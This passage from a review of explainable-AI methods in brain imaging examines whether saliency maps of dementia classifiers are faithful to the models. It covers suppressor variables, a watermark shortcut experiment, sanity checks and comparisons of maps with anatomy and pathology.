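Each number in the corrected pattern is proportional to the covariance between one measurement and the model's output. The correction therefore works when the model is linear and its output varies with the disease but not with the noise. If a model subtracts only half of head size, its output is $z+0.5d$ and the corrected pattern is (1.2, 0.4). Head size correctly reappears in the pattern because the output now varies with it.

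The correction can also highlight measurements that the model ignores. Suppose researchers add the volume of the amygdala, which shrinks with the disease as much as the hippocampus does but has some noise of its own. The model can already compute $z$ exactly, so the amygdala gets a weight of 0. But its corrected value is 1, because amygdala volume varies with the output. The corrected pattern shows where in the brain the disease signal appears, but it doesn't reliably show which measurements the model used.

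*Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* applied the correction to a linear brain-age model. In the resulting pattern, intensity fell with age in deep cortical areas and rose at the borders between grey matter and other tissue, probably because of fluid in older brains.

Deep networks are harder to correct because they have no single set of voxel weights that applies to every scan. A voxel may also matter only in combination with others, which a covariance can miss. Researchers could still compute each voxel's covariance with the network's output, but the resulting map would resemble an ordinary comparison of people with high and low scores, however the network arrived at those scores. Two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend the correction to non-linear models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) reports that they exclude suppressors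 under well-defined conditions and have done better than earlier methods in some non-linear benchmarks.

### Watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs

A map that highlights a suppressor is at least showing something the model uses. But many maps may mainly show whatever stands out in the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark in the upper part of some photographs and made three versions of the data:

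- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a usable shortcut.
- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was uninformative.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the networks' AUROC on test photographs, which is the probability that a network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

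| Training data | Tested on confounded photographs | Tested on balanced photographs | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. A useful explanation method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

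Clark and colleagues tried five methods: Integrated Gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They computed maps for every test photograph with and without the watermark, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average score over the whole image. For all three groups of networks, the ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it.

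The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (as it was in the confounded version but not the balanced one) explained only 2–3%. The ratio was highest in the networks trained without any watermarks.

For comparison, Clark and colleagues ran a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. Its maps were similar to those of the explanation methods. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in the filter's ratio and 51% of the variation in the ratio for the photographs' raw brightness.

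They then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them about equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal except in the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, much as the edge detector did.

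A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the lightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been informative in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes only in the networks that had learned to use lightness as a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance scores depend mainly on how conspicuous a feature is. However, their evidence doesn't show that every map highlighting a watermark was wrong. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had one, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful map could show that. The maps' response to reversed colours is harder to defend, because reversing the colours didn't change how well the networks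 did the task.

The results are most damaging for the use of heatmaps to find shortcuts. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains* recounts the best-known success of LRP, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that a watermark can be bright in a heatmap whether or not it is a shortcut. But the researchers in the horse case also edited the pictures, which gave them much better evidence than the heatmap. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they inserted it into a picture of a car, the classifier called the car a horse.

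### Whether the same happens with ventricles

Clark and colleagues used small photographs, one type of network and default settings, so their percentages don't apply to brain scans. But the ventricles resemble the watermark in that they contrast strongly with the tissue around them and lie in roughly the same place in every scan. They are larger in dementia, so even an edge detector would give different maps for patients and controls. A difference between the two groups' heatmaps at the ventricles is therefore not enough to show that the network uses them.

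In the brain-scan benchmark in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, LRP tended to highlight high-contrast structures such as the ventricles and brain stem, which is consistent with the watermark results. SmoothGrad's success in that benchmark doesn't contradict the watermark results, because Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad.

The two studies are harder to reconcile on Input × Gradient. It did well on brain scans, but one of the LRP versions that followed the watermark is only a slight modification of it. This may be because the studies tested different things. Siegel and colleagues checked whether the useful region scored higher than the rest of the brain, while Clark and colleagues checked whether a conspicuous feature scored above average even when it was useless, and both can be true of the same map.

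SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the brightness of each voxel, so it should avoid the effect that reversed colours exposed. Researchers can test any method for this effect without training a new network. They invert the brightness of each scan and add a first step to the network that inverts it back. Each person's output then stays the same, so any change in the absolute values of the map's scores comes from the explanation method.

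SmoothGrad might still respond too strongly to edges. A direct test would adapt the watermark experiment to brain scans. Researchers would train one dementia classifier on patients and controls who differ in ventricle size and another on groups matched for it, then compare the two networks' maps for the same scans. If the ventricles are equally bright in both maps, the map doesn't show whether the network learned to associate large ventricles with dementia. The second network could use the ventricles as a suppressor, though, which would complicate the comparison.

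### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simpler test. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, so researchers replace the weights with random numbers and compare the new map with the original. They can randomize all the layers at once, randomize one layer after another until all are random, or randomize a single layer while leaving the others intact. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

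In a second test, researchers train the same type of network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can fit its training data only by memorising individual images. Its filters may still respond to edges and textures, so it can be a more demanding comparison than a network with random weights. For dementia, researchers should shuffle diagnoses between people rather than between scans, preferably among people of the same sex and similar age. The shuffled labels then keep their association with age and sex but lose any further association with the disease.

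According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed both tests. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods gave very similar maps whether the network was trained on real or shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures of similarity between maps from the original study: rank correlation, a structural similarity score, and a correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. The measures don't always agree, and sometimes one distinguished two maps that looked alike. In brain imaging, researchers should leave out the empty space around the head, because two maps that are both zero there will correlate for that reason alone.

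Recomputing the result the paper relies on is often more useful. Suppose the average score in the hippocampus is three times the whole-brain average. If 20 networks trained on shuffled labels give ratios between 2.6 and 3.3, the original ratio is no evidence that the network learned to use the hippocampus for diagnosis, even if the maps differ elsewhere.

A method can also fail these tests because the pictures contain only one object, which its maps may highlight for trained and random networks alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed this one by highlighting the right object for each network. A brain scan contains many structures, but the same few may stand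 out in every map. Researchers who have already trained two networks, each to predict the corrected measurement of a different region, can run an equivalent test by checking whether the networks' maps of the same scans differ clearly.

The random-weights test is easy to pass. Even a procedure that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because different weights would produce different speckle.

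### New starting points and edge filters

Researchers can also retrain the network several times on the real labels, each time from a different random starting point. If the hippocampus is bright in one network's map and dark in another's, both maps may be faithful, because the networks may have learned different solutions. But the researchers can't present either map as evidence about the disease in general.

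A map can be wrong even if retraining the network produces the same result. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate age, then compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched controls. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the area around the ventricles contributed more to the estimates in patients than in controls, but according to SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient, it contributed less. The methods disagreed in the same way when the team retrained the network from a new starting point and with the data in a different order, so at least one of the two groups of methods is consistently wrong.

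A comparison with an edge filter can reveal one kind of consistent error. In three dimensions, a simple Laplace filter adds up the brightness of a voxel's six neighbours and subtracts six times its own:

$$L_i=\Big|\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_j-6x_i\Big|$$

Researchers can apply this filter to every scan and process the results exactly as they process the saliency maps. They can also use the average scan as a second comparison map, since some methods follow brightness more than edges. If the edge map has a correlation of 0.40 with the reference map of the disease and the saliency map has one of 0.43, the network has added very little to the agreement. Researchers can also test whether saliency still predicts the reference map across regions in a regression that includes edge strength and brightness.

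A saliency map that resembles an edge map may still be faithful to the network. Atrophy moves the borders of brain structures, so a network that measures atrophy may well depend on edges. In that case, it is more informative to compare the map with maps from networks that have random weights or were trained on shuffled labels.

### Removing a region and training again

If a map highlights the hippocampus, one test is to remove the hippocampus from the scans and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. Training a new network on the altered scans ensures that accuracy doesn't fall merely because the images are unfamiliar. But the new network may have learned something different, so retraining shows whether the task requires the region, not whether the original network used it.

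Removing correlated regions one at a time can understate their importance. Suppose that measurements of the hippocampus and the amygdala each equal the disease effect $z$, which has a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2. A model that uses both regions explains 91% of the variance in $z$, and a model that uses either one alone explains 83%. Removing one region therefore lowers the explained variance by only 8 percentage points, although the model explains nothing without both.

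Suppressors cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, removing head size lowers the explained variance from 100% to 50%. This makes head size look about six times as important as the hippocampus did in the amygdala example, even though head size contains no information about the disease. Haufe and colleagues (2026) make this objection to removal tests in general. Removing suppressors makes predictions worse, so an explanation method that highlights them will appear faithful.

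Removing correlated regions together, for example the whole medial temporal lobe, makes the test more informative. So does reversing the test by training a network on one region alone. A network trained only on the hippocampus would do fairly well, while one trained only on head size would do no better than chance. If removing a region makes a model less accurate, but a network trained on that region alone does no better than chance, the region may be a suppressor.

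For the original network, researchers can edit the test scans more gently, much as in the horse experiment. They could replace a patient's hippocampus with one from a healthy person of similar age and head size, and check whether the score moves towards "healthy". As a control, they would also need to swap hippocampi between pairs of patients, because the seams around the pasted region might affect the score.

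### What counts as a correct explanation

None of these tests determines whether a map of the model $x_1-x_2$ should highlight head size. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to what the model predicts. Head size is important only in the first sense.

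Haufe and colleagues think the second sense is necessary for most purposes people have in mind. They want explanation methods to have the "statistical association property", which means a feature gets a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and two other popular methods, SHAP and LIME, lack it.

Their argument is about how people use explanations. A doctor may reject a good model because it highlights an unexpected region, even though that region is only a suppressor. A scientist may report the suppressor as a newly discovered site of the disease. Someone looking for a treatment may try to change the suppressor, which could alter the model's output but not the patient's illness. The 2014 paper gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. Using a simpler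 model doesn't solve the problem, since it occurs even with $x_1-x_2$, which is about as simple as a model can be.

Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to researchers who invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They propose that researchers first ask what users need to know, then define a correct answer mathematically, and only then design a method and test it on data where the answer is known. They expect several definitions to result, because no single explanation can answer every user's question. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician whether a model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs the model uses at all.

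Others hold that an explanation should describe the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives the example of the function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and treats its weights as the gradient-based explanation. On this view, −1 is the correct score for head size, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about dementia. If a hospital's software measures head size wrongly, $x_1-x_2$ will give wrong results for its patients, and a map without head size would not show why. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need this kind of information about a model.

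A method can satisfy the statistical association property without using the model, for example by mapping the differences between patients and controls. The property can also exclude features that matter only in combination. For example, a disease might make the left and right hippocampus differ in size, while the distribution of sizes on each side stays the same as in healthy people. Neither side alone would be associated with the disease, so both would have to score zero, even though a model could diagnose the disease by comparing them.

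Siegel and colleagues, a team that includes Haufe, take a position close to his. They acknowledge that correcting a region's measurement for the rest of the brain turns other regions into suppressors. But they consider suppressors "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and argue that biomedical maps should prioritise regions directly related to the target. Their benchmark therefore counts a highlighted suppressor as an error even if the network used it. SmoothGrad did well under this rule, although in a linear model it would highlight suppressors. One likely reason is that features such as overall brain size involve very many voxels, so each voxel gets a low score and is removed when the team keeps only the top 1%. A small, compact suppressor might remain in the map.

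To claim that a network has learned real neuroscience, researchers need two kinds of evidence about a region that a map highlights. They need to show that its measurement differs between patients and controls, and that changing it in the scans alters the network's predictions. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a model with separate tests of each feature can distinguish these two kinds of importance.

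| | Differs between patients and controls | Does not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alters the predictions | The network uses an informative feature, which may be a sign of the disease or a shortcut | Probably a suppressor, or something conspicuous that disturbs the network |
| Changing it has no effect | The feature is informative, but the network doesn't use it or can get the same information elsewhere | The highlight is probably an artefact of the explanation method |

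Both answers depend on what the researchers measure and change. For example, the imaginary disease of mismatched hippocampi would look like suppression unless they compared the two sides.

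## Comparing dementia maps with known anatomy and pathology

After testing whether a map reflects the model, researchers can check whether it matches what Alzheimer's disease does to the brain. Published comparisons range from naming the map's bright regions to checking those regions against pathology, and the weaker kinds of comparison are the most common.

### Naming regions and adding up relevance

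The easiest comparison is to list the regions with the most relevance and cite papers that link them to the disease. Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a convolutional network on 969 ADNI scans from 344 people and reached 77% accuracy. They computed relevance maps in four ways. Two used gradients, and the other two hid part of the scan, either a sliding cube or one atlas region at a time, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. They then added up the relevance in each region and, because they had no ground truth, looked for regions that the medical literature associates with Alzheimer's disease.

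In patients, the middle temporal gyrus had the highest relevance with all four methods, with 6.1% of the relevance using plain gradients and 29.7% when the team hid whole regions. The hippocampus was among the top four regions only with the method that hid whole regions, at 4.1%. With plain gradients, the top four included part of the cerebellum.

A ranking like this partly reflects region size. The middle temporal gyrus is one of the larger regions in the atlas. If it fills 5% of the brain, a map with the same value everywhere would put 5% of its relevance there, so 6.1% may be barely above chance. Hiding a large region also alters more of the scan than hiding a small one.

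*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem with LRP, where a region's total relevance closely followed its size. The paper added two other summaries, the mean, which is the total divided by the number of voxels, and the gain, which is a patient's total divided by the average total in healthy people. The table uses invented numbers to show how the three summaries can disagree.

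| Region | Voxels | Mean, patients | Mean, controls | Total, patients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large temporal gyrus | 40,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 40,000 | 2 |
| Hippocampus | 4,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 16,000 | 4 |
| Small nucleus | 200 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Quiet strip of cortex | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 6 |

The temporal gyrus has the highest total because it is large, although each hippocampal voxel has four times as much relevance. The small nucleus has the highest mean, but a few noisy voxels could produce that. If noise were independent across voxels, an average over 200 voxels would vary about 14 times as much as one over 40,000, so small regions tend to rank near the top or bottom by mean. The strip of cortex has the highest gain only because its relevance in controls is close to zero. A paper that reports one of these rankings should report the others too.

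Gain has a further problem when used with LRP. LRP distributes the network's output score over the scan, so people with higher Alzheimer's scores have more relevance in total. If patients score 0.9 on average and controls 0.2, every region will have a gain of about 4.5 even when the relevance is distributed identically in both groups. This effect probably explains part of why Böhle and colleagues found much more relevance in patients' maps than in controls' maps, a difference they counted in LRP's favour. Dividing each map by its total before comparing the groups would remove the effect.

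The regions with the highest gain in their study included the hippocampus and amygdala, as expected, but also the transverse temporal gyrus. This gyrus contains the primary auditory cortex, which Alzheimer's pathology usually reaches late. The list of the ten regions with the highest gain also changed considerably with the LRP setting that controls how much negative evidence counts.

Munroe and colleagues report that studies using LRP and guided backpropagation consistently found the hippocampi and other temporal structures important for Alzheimer's classification. But the two studies in their table each used 344 ADNI participants, the same number as Rieke and colleagues, so the agreement probably comes from analysing the same people several times.

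Papers still commonly name the brain regions that their models find important. *Synergistic medical genetic evolutionary optimization and deep convolutional generative augmentation* (2025) reports average importance scores of 0.45 for the hippocampus and 0.38 for the amygdala, and describes this as "validating the model's clinical relevance".

### Correlating relevance with hippocampal volume

Correlating a map with a measured quantity is a stricter test than comparing it with a list of regions, because the map has to vary between people as the quantity does. In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 663 ADNI scans: 254 from healthy people, 220 from people with mild cognitive impairment and 189 from people with Alzheimer's dementia. They tested it on 1,655 people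 from a later phase of ADNI, the Australian AIBL study and the German DELCODE study. Before training, they adjusted the grey matter maps for age, sex, head size and scanner strength.

Relevance in the hippocampus was expected to be higher in scans where the hippocampus was smaller. In the DELCODE sample, the correlation between relevance and hippocampal size was −0.87. Among ten networks trained on different subsets of the ADNI scans, the correlations ranged from −0.88 to −0.44, with a median of −0.84.

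Böhle and colleagues earlier found a correlation of −0.56 with LRP and almost none with guided backpropagation (0.10). They included only patients the network had classified correctly, whereas Dyrba and colleagues also included healthy people. Mixing the groups can produce a correlation by itself. If patients and controls each make up half the sample and differ by two standard deviations in both hippocampal volume and hippocampal relevance, the correlation in the whole sample will be −0.5 even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. Reporting the correlation separately for each diagnosis would show how much of the −0.87 comes from differences between individuals.

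Because LRP relevance depends on the output score, a person with a high Alzheimer's score tends to have more relevance everywhere. Hippocampal volume correlated with whole-brain relevance (−0.62). Its correlation with hippocampal relevance was clearly stronger, so part of that relationship seems specific to the hippocampus.

Hippocampal volume was not fully independent of the network's relevance scores. Dyrba and colleagues calculated the volume from the same kind of processed grey matter maps that they gave the network, and used the same atlas outline to measure the volume and add up the relevance. An error in registration could therefore affect both numbers. A volume measured by hand or from a second scan would be a better comparison.

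The study also tested whether more accurate networks rely more on the expected regions, but the result was inconclusive. Among the ten networks, those whose relevance was more closely linked to hippocampal volume tended to be better at separating people with mild cognitive impairment from controls ($r=0.61$, $p=0.059$). With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is wide, from about −0.03 to 0.90.

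Hippocampal volume alone separated people with Alzheimer's dementia from controls with an AUROC of 0.917, 0.927 and 0.943 in the three test samples. The network reached 0.913, 0.950 and 0.953. We would expect such similar scores if the network mostly measured the hippocampus and other structures that shrink with it, though it could have used a different set of related regions and done equally well.

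Dyrba and colleagues tested the model directly by simulating atrophy in one healthy person's scan. They halved the grey matter values inside a 30 mm cube and moved the cube through the scan. The predicted probability of disease rose most when the cube was over regions that the group maps also highlighted. LRP relevance increased most when the edge of the cube just touched those regions, perhaps because the network responds to thinning or because the cube created an artificial edge. The team calls the result preliminary because it comes from one person.

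### Measuring overlap with a meta-analysis

Comparing the whole map with a reference based on other people's scans leaves researchers fewer choices. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) trained networks on scans of 250 ADNI patients and 252 controls. Their reference pooled 77 comparisons of grey matter from studies independent of ADNI, covering 3,817 people and 773 reported locations.

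They tried 32 versions of their network and kept the most accurate, which reached 87%. For each of the 502 people, they computed maps with LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map. They then averaged each method's maps. For comparison, they used the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies people by a weighted sum of their voxel values and reached 81% accuracy.

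To compare each map with the reference, they kept the voxels above a threshold and calculated the Dice overlap:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of highlighted voxels and $B$ is the set of voxels in the reference. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. For each method, the team tried 17 levels of smoothing with 50 thresholds and reported the best of the 850 results. They also generated 10,000 simulated scans from 250 healthy people and brightened the hippocampus in half of the scans, so that the correct answer was known.

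| Map | Best overlap with the meta-analysis | Smoothing used | Best overlap with the brightened hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm | 0.763 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 7 mm | 0.766 |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 12 mm | 0.744 |

Integrated Gradients did best in both tests, but its lead over Guided Grad-CAM on the real scans was only 0.01. All these maps come from a single network design, so a lead that small is not a good reason to choose one method over the other. When the team generated the simulated scans from one person instead of 250, the SVM weights (0.694) did better than both LRP (0.581) and Guided Grad-CAM (0.593).

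Choosing the smoothing and threshold by their agreement with the reference also makes every score somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues justify trying several settings by noting that a meta-analysis involves an unknown amount of smoothing. This is a fair reason, but they could have chosen the settings using half of the participants and reported the score for the other half.

LRP can have an overlap of 0.502 with the meta-analysis despite its frequent false positives in the UK Biobank benchmark, because the meta-analysis covers many regions. Relevance that LRP wrongly spreads from the hippocampus to other affected regions therefore counts as correct in this comparison. Suppose the reference contains 100 units of tissue and a network uses only 10 of them, all in the hippocampus. A perfectly faithful map of those 10 units would have a Dice overlap of 0.18, while a map that highlighted 100 units,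 half of them inside the reference, would score 0.50.

Averaging also hides errors in individual maps. The benchmark scored each person's map separately, while Wang and colleagues averaged the maps over 502 people before setting a threshold, so a bright spot that appeared in only a few maps would disappear. They had also removed white matter and the ventricles from the scans, so LRP had little chance of highlighting the ventricles by mistake. Even so, LRP had the lowest overlap and the noisiest map of the three heatmap methods. An overlap of 0.50 is also modest, because if the two sets are equally large, half of the highlighted tissue lies outside the reference.

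### Comparing maps with iron, tau and post-mortem tissue

Atrophy is a late and fairly unspecific result of disease, so a map that agreed with the underlying pathology would be better evidence. Training the network on a different kind of scan is one way to get closer to tissue chemistry. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues, 2024) used R2\* maps, which record how quickly the MRI signal fades in each voxel. In grey matter, R2\* rises with iron concentration, as an earlier post-mortem study had confirmed. In people with Alzheimer's disease, iron often accumulates in the basal ganglia, deep structures that include the caudate, putamen and pallidum.

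The team used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 controls, all taken with the same scanning protocol. They trained the network to keep its relevance inside the brain, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 76%. They then used an extension of LRP that makes a separate map for each of eight internal channels, which they call concepts. The four most important concepts all had high relevance in and around the basal ganglia.

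Measurements of the scans partly supported this finding. In the left putamen, the median R2\* was 27.5 per second in controls and 30.1 in patients, and the right side was similar. The caudate showed a smaller increase. But in the left pallidum, R2\* hardly differed between the groups ($p=0.40$), although relevance there differed significantly in all four concepts. The direction of the relevance differences also varied between concepts. One concept had more relevance in controls, which the team interpreted as a preference for low R2\*, and another had more in patients, interpreted as a preference for high R2\*. The prediction is weak if a difference in either direction counts as agreement.

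The paper describes its results as in line with histology, but that histology came from earlier studies of other people, and nobody compared the relevance maps with tissue from the participants. The basal ganglia are also among the brightest structures on an R2\* map, at about 36 per second in the pallidum compared with 16 in the hippocampus. LRP can follow brightness, so relevance maps from an untrained network are needed to show how much of the relevance in the basal ganglia comes from training.

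The training method also affected the maps. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, trained three versions of the network on the same data. Ordinary training on whole heads gave 64% accuracy, skull-stripping raised it to 77%, and relevance-guided training on whole heads gave 76%. The team clustered each network's heatmaps by similarity. The skull-stripped network's maps depended more on the brain mask and brain volume, while the relevance-guided network's maps highlighted the basal ganglia. Only the relevance-guided network's maps formed clusters that matched the diagnoses, and only after the team had warped them to a common template.

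Two networks with almost the same accuracy therefore seem to have used different information. The guided training again used a whole-brain mask, so the focus on the basal ganglia somewhat supports the idea that iron is a usable sign of Alzheimer's disease in these scans. But the study also shows that a network can do about as well while relying less on that sign.

Comparisons with tau PET or autopsy are much rarer, though recent studies have the kind of data they need. Hu, Moloney and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma and MRI biomarkers predict post‐mortem tau pathology*, used autopsy data from 63 people to build models that predict tau in the hippocampus and parietal lobe from markers measured during life. They stained the tissue with two antibodies, one for an earlier and one for a later stage of tangle development. Measurements like these would let researchers test whether people with more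 tau in the parietal lobe than in the hippocampus also have relatively more saliency in the parietal lobe, although this study did not examine saliency maps.

Autopsy can also supply the labels. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (2026) trained and tested models against six types of pathology confirmed after death. Besides amyloid and tau, these included hippocampal sclerosis and deposits of the protein TDP-43, both of which can accompany a severely shrunken hippocampus in people without much Alzheimer's pathology. A bright hippocampus on a T1 map is therefore compatible with several diseases. Autopsy labels avoid the errors of clinical diagnosis but don't make the maps correct, so the maps would still need to be compared with the location of the pathology.

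*Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* (2026) compared average saliency between groups with different pathologies, using a model that estimated age rather than diagnosis. Saliency in the amygdala, hippocampus, fusiform gyrus and entorhinal cortex was higher in people with Alzheimer's pathology than in unimpaired people. The increase was most widespread in those who also had Lewy bodies, the protein deposits found in Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. The paper presents the maps as a source of hypotheses rather than evidence of tissue loss, which is appropriate because a difference between average maps could have many causes.

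The missing test requires a T1 model applied to people who have also had a tau PET scan. Researchers could correlate saliency with tau across regions in each patient, then repeat the calculation after pairing each map with another patient's tau scan. If the correlation were 0.40 for correct pairs and 0.39 for mismatched ones, the map would follow the average course of the disease but contain almost no information about the individual's tau. A network trained on tau scans could not provide this test, because its map would show only which parts of the tau scan it used. Dyrba and colleagues list an example by Jo and colleagues, who trained a network on tau scans from 66 patients and 66 controls and mapped its relevance with LRP.

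A low correlation between patients' maps and their own tau scans would not prove that the network fails to use signs of the disease, because tissue loss follows tau imperfectly. The correlation between tau and measured atrophy in the same patients would provide a benchmark, since a map of a T1 scan is unlikely to agree with tau much better than the atrophy on that scan does. Patients whose tau spares the medial temporal lobe would be especially useful, because maps that highlight the hippocampus in everyone should match their tau poorly.

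### Telling Alzheimer's disease from other dementias

A network can separate patients from healthy people by detecting almost any kind of brain shrinkage. Separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia is harder because both involve shrinkage. Frontotemporal dementia mainly affects the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, while Alzheimer's disease usually does more damage towards the back of the brain, in areas such as the precuneus. The hippocampus can shrink in both, so a good map of what distinguishes the two diseases should also highlight other regions.

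*An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (2025) used a design suited to this comparison. It trained one network to distinguish healthy people, people with Alzheimer's disease or memory-related mild cognitive impairment, and people with frontotemporal dementia, and then analysed LRP maps region by region. Its frontotemporal group combined a behavioural form with two language forms, semantic dementia and progressive nonfluent aphasia. These forms have different patterns of atrophy, so an average map for the whole group may not resemble any of them.

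Even with three classes, a map of the Alzheimer's score alone can highlight features that merely distinguish patients from healthy people. To find out why the network chose Alzheimer's disease over frontotemporal dementia, researchers can explain the difference between the two scores. With SmoothGrad this means averaging

$$\frac{\partial\,(S_{\text{AD}}-S_{\text{FTD}})}{\partial x_i}$$

over the noisy copies of the scan. With LRP, they should first check that the maps for the two scores differ at all, given that most LRP rules produced nearly identical rankings for a network's first and second choices on photographs.

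The reference also has to be specific to the disease. Suppose the Alzheimer's map has an overlap of 0.50 with a meta-analysis of Alzheimer's disease and 0.48 with one of frontotemporal dementia. The near-equal overlaps show that the map mostly reflects atrophy common to both diseases, which the first overlap alone would not reveal. Each disease's map should match its own reference clearly better than it matches the other disease's.

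### Current practice in a 2026 model

*Parcel2Progression* (Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri, 2026) built the atlas into the network. Its transformer divides a scan into 69 anatomical regions, or parcels, computes one summary for each, and learns how much weight to give each summary. This keeps large regions from dominating simply because they contain more voxels. Using all of a person's available scans, the model reached 89% balanced accuracy for Alzheimer's disease on ADNI and 78% for predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia.

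The team did more checks than most earlier studies. They used linear regression to remove information about age, sex, scanner and site from the model's internal features, and the features still predicted diagnosis as well as before. They also made 10,000 artificial volumes containing 16 simple shapes and altered a few shapes in half of them. The model gave its highest weights to the altered shapes. This test is useful because the correct answer is known, but the alterations were strong and the shapes were separate, whereas the regions affected by Alzheimer's disease lie close together and shrink together.

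On real scans, Venkatesh and colleagues still judged the maps largely by citing earlier research. The hippocampus, amygdala and parahippocampal regions stood out, as expected. But they also interpreted saliency in the intracalcarine cortex as a sign of progression, although this area contains the primary visual cortex, which typical Alzheimer's disease affects late. They took a steady ranking of regions in patients with Alzheimer's disease as a sign of advancing disease, and attributed a fluctuating ranking in people with stable mild cognitive impairment to the varied causes of that condition. It's hard to see which pattern they would have counted as disagreeing with earlier research.

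The paper offers another argument for faithfulness, namely that the saliency scores and attention rollout highlight largely the same regions. But the two calculations share an ingredient. In slightly simplified form, the saliency of parcel $p$ and the rollout score of patch $k$ are

$$\text{saliency}_p\propto\max\Big(0,\ \alpha_p\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial g_p}\Big),\qquad \text{rollout}_k=r_k\sum_p M_{kp}\,\alpha_p$$

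where $g_p$ is the raw score that the network gives the parcel, $\alpha_p$ is the weight computed from it, $M_{kp}$ is the share of the patch that belongs to the parcel, and $r_k$ comes from the attention weights. A parcel with a large $\alpha_p$ will tend to be bright in both maps, so some of the agreement is built in.

Venkatesh and colleagues also trained the model to distinguish frontotemporal dementia from healthy ageing, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 85%, which shows that the design works for a second disease. But they did not test whether it could distinguish frontotemporal dementia from Alzheimer's disease, so it is unclear whether its maps are specific to either disease.

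### Baselines for an overlap score

An overlap of 0.55 with a meta-analysis is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler maps would score. The first to try is a group-difference map, which compares patients and controls voxel by voxel without a neural network. Researchers should make it from the same training scans and use the same search over smoothing and thresholds. The meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues used is a summary of group differences, so this baseline would probably score well. It would also show roughly how much agreement is possible with the ADNI scans.

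If the network's map and the group-difference map score about the same, the overlap is no evidence that the network learned anything beyond ordinary group differences. A lower score for the network is not necessarily a failure, because a network can classify people accurately without using regions that only repeat information from other regions.

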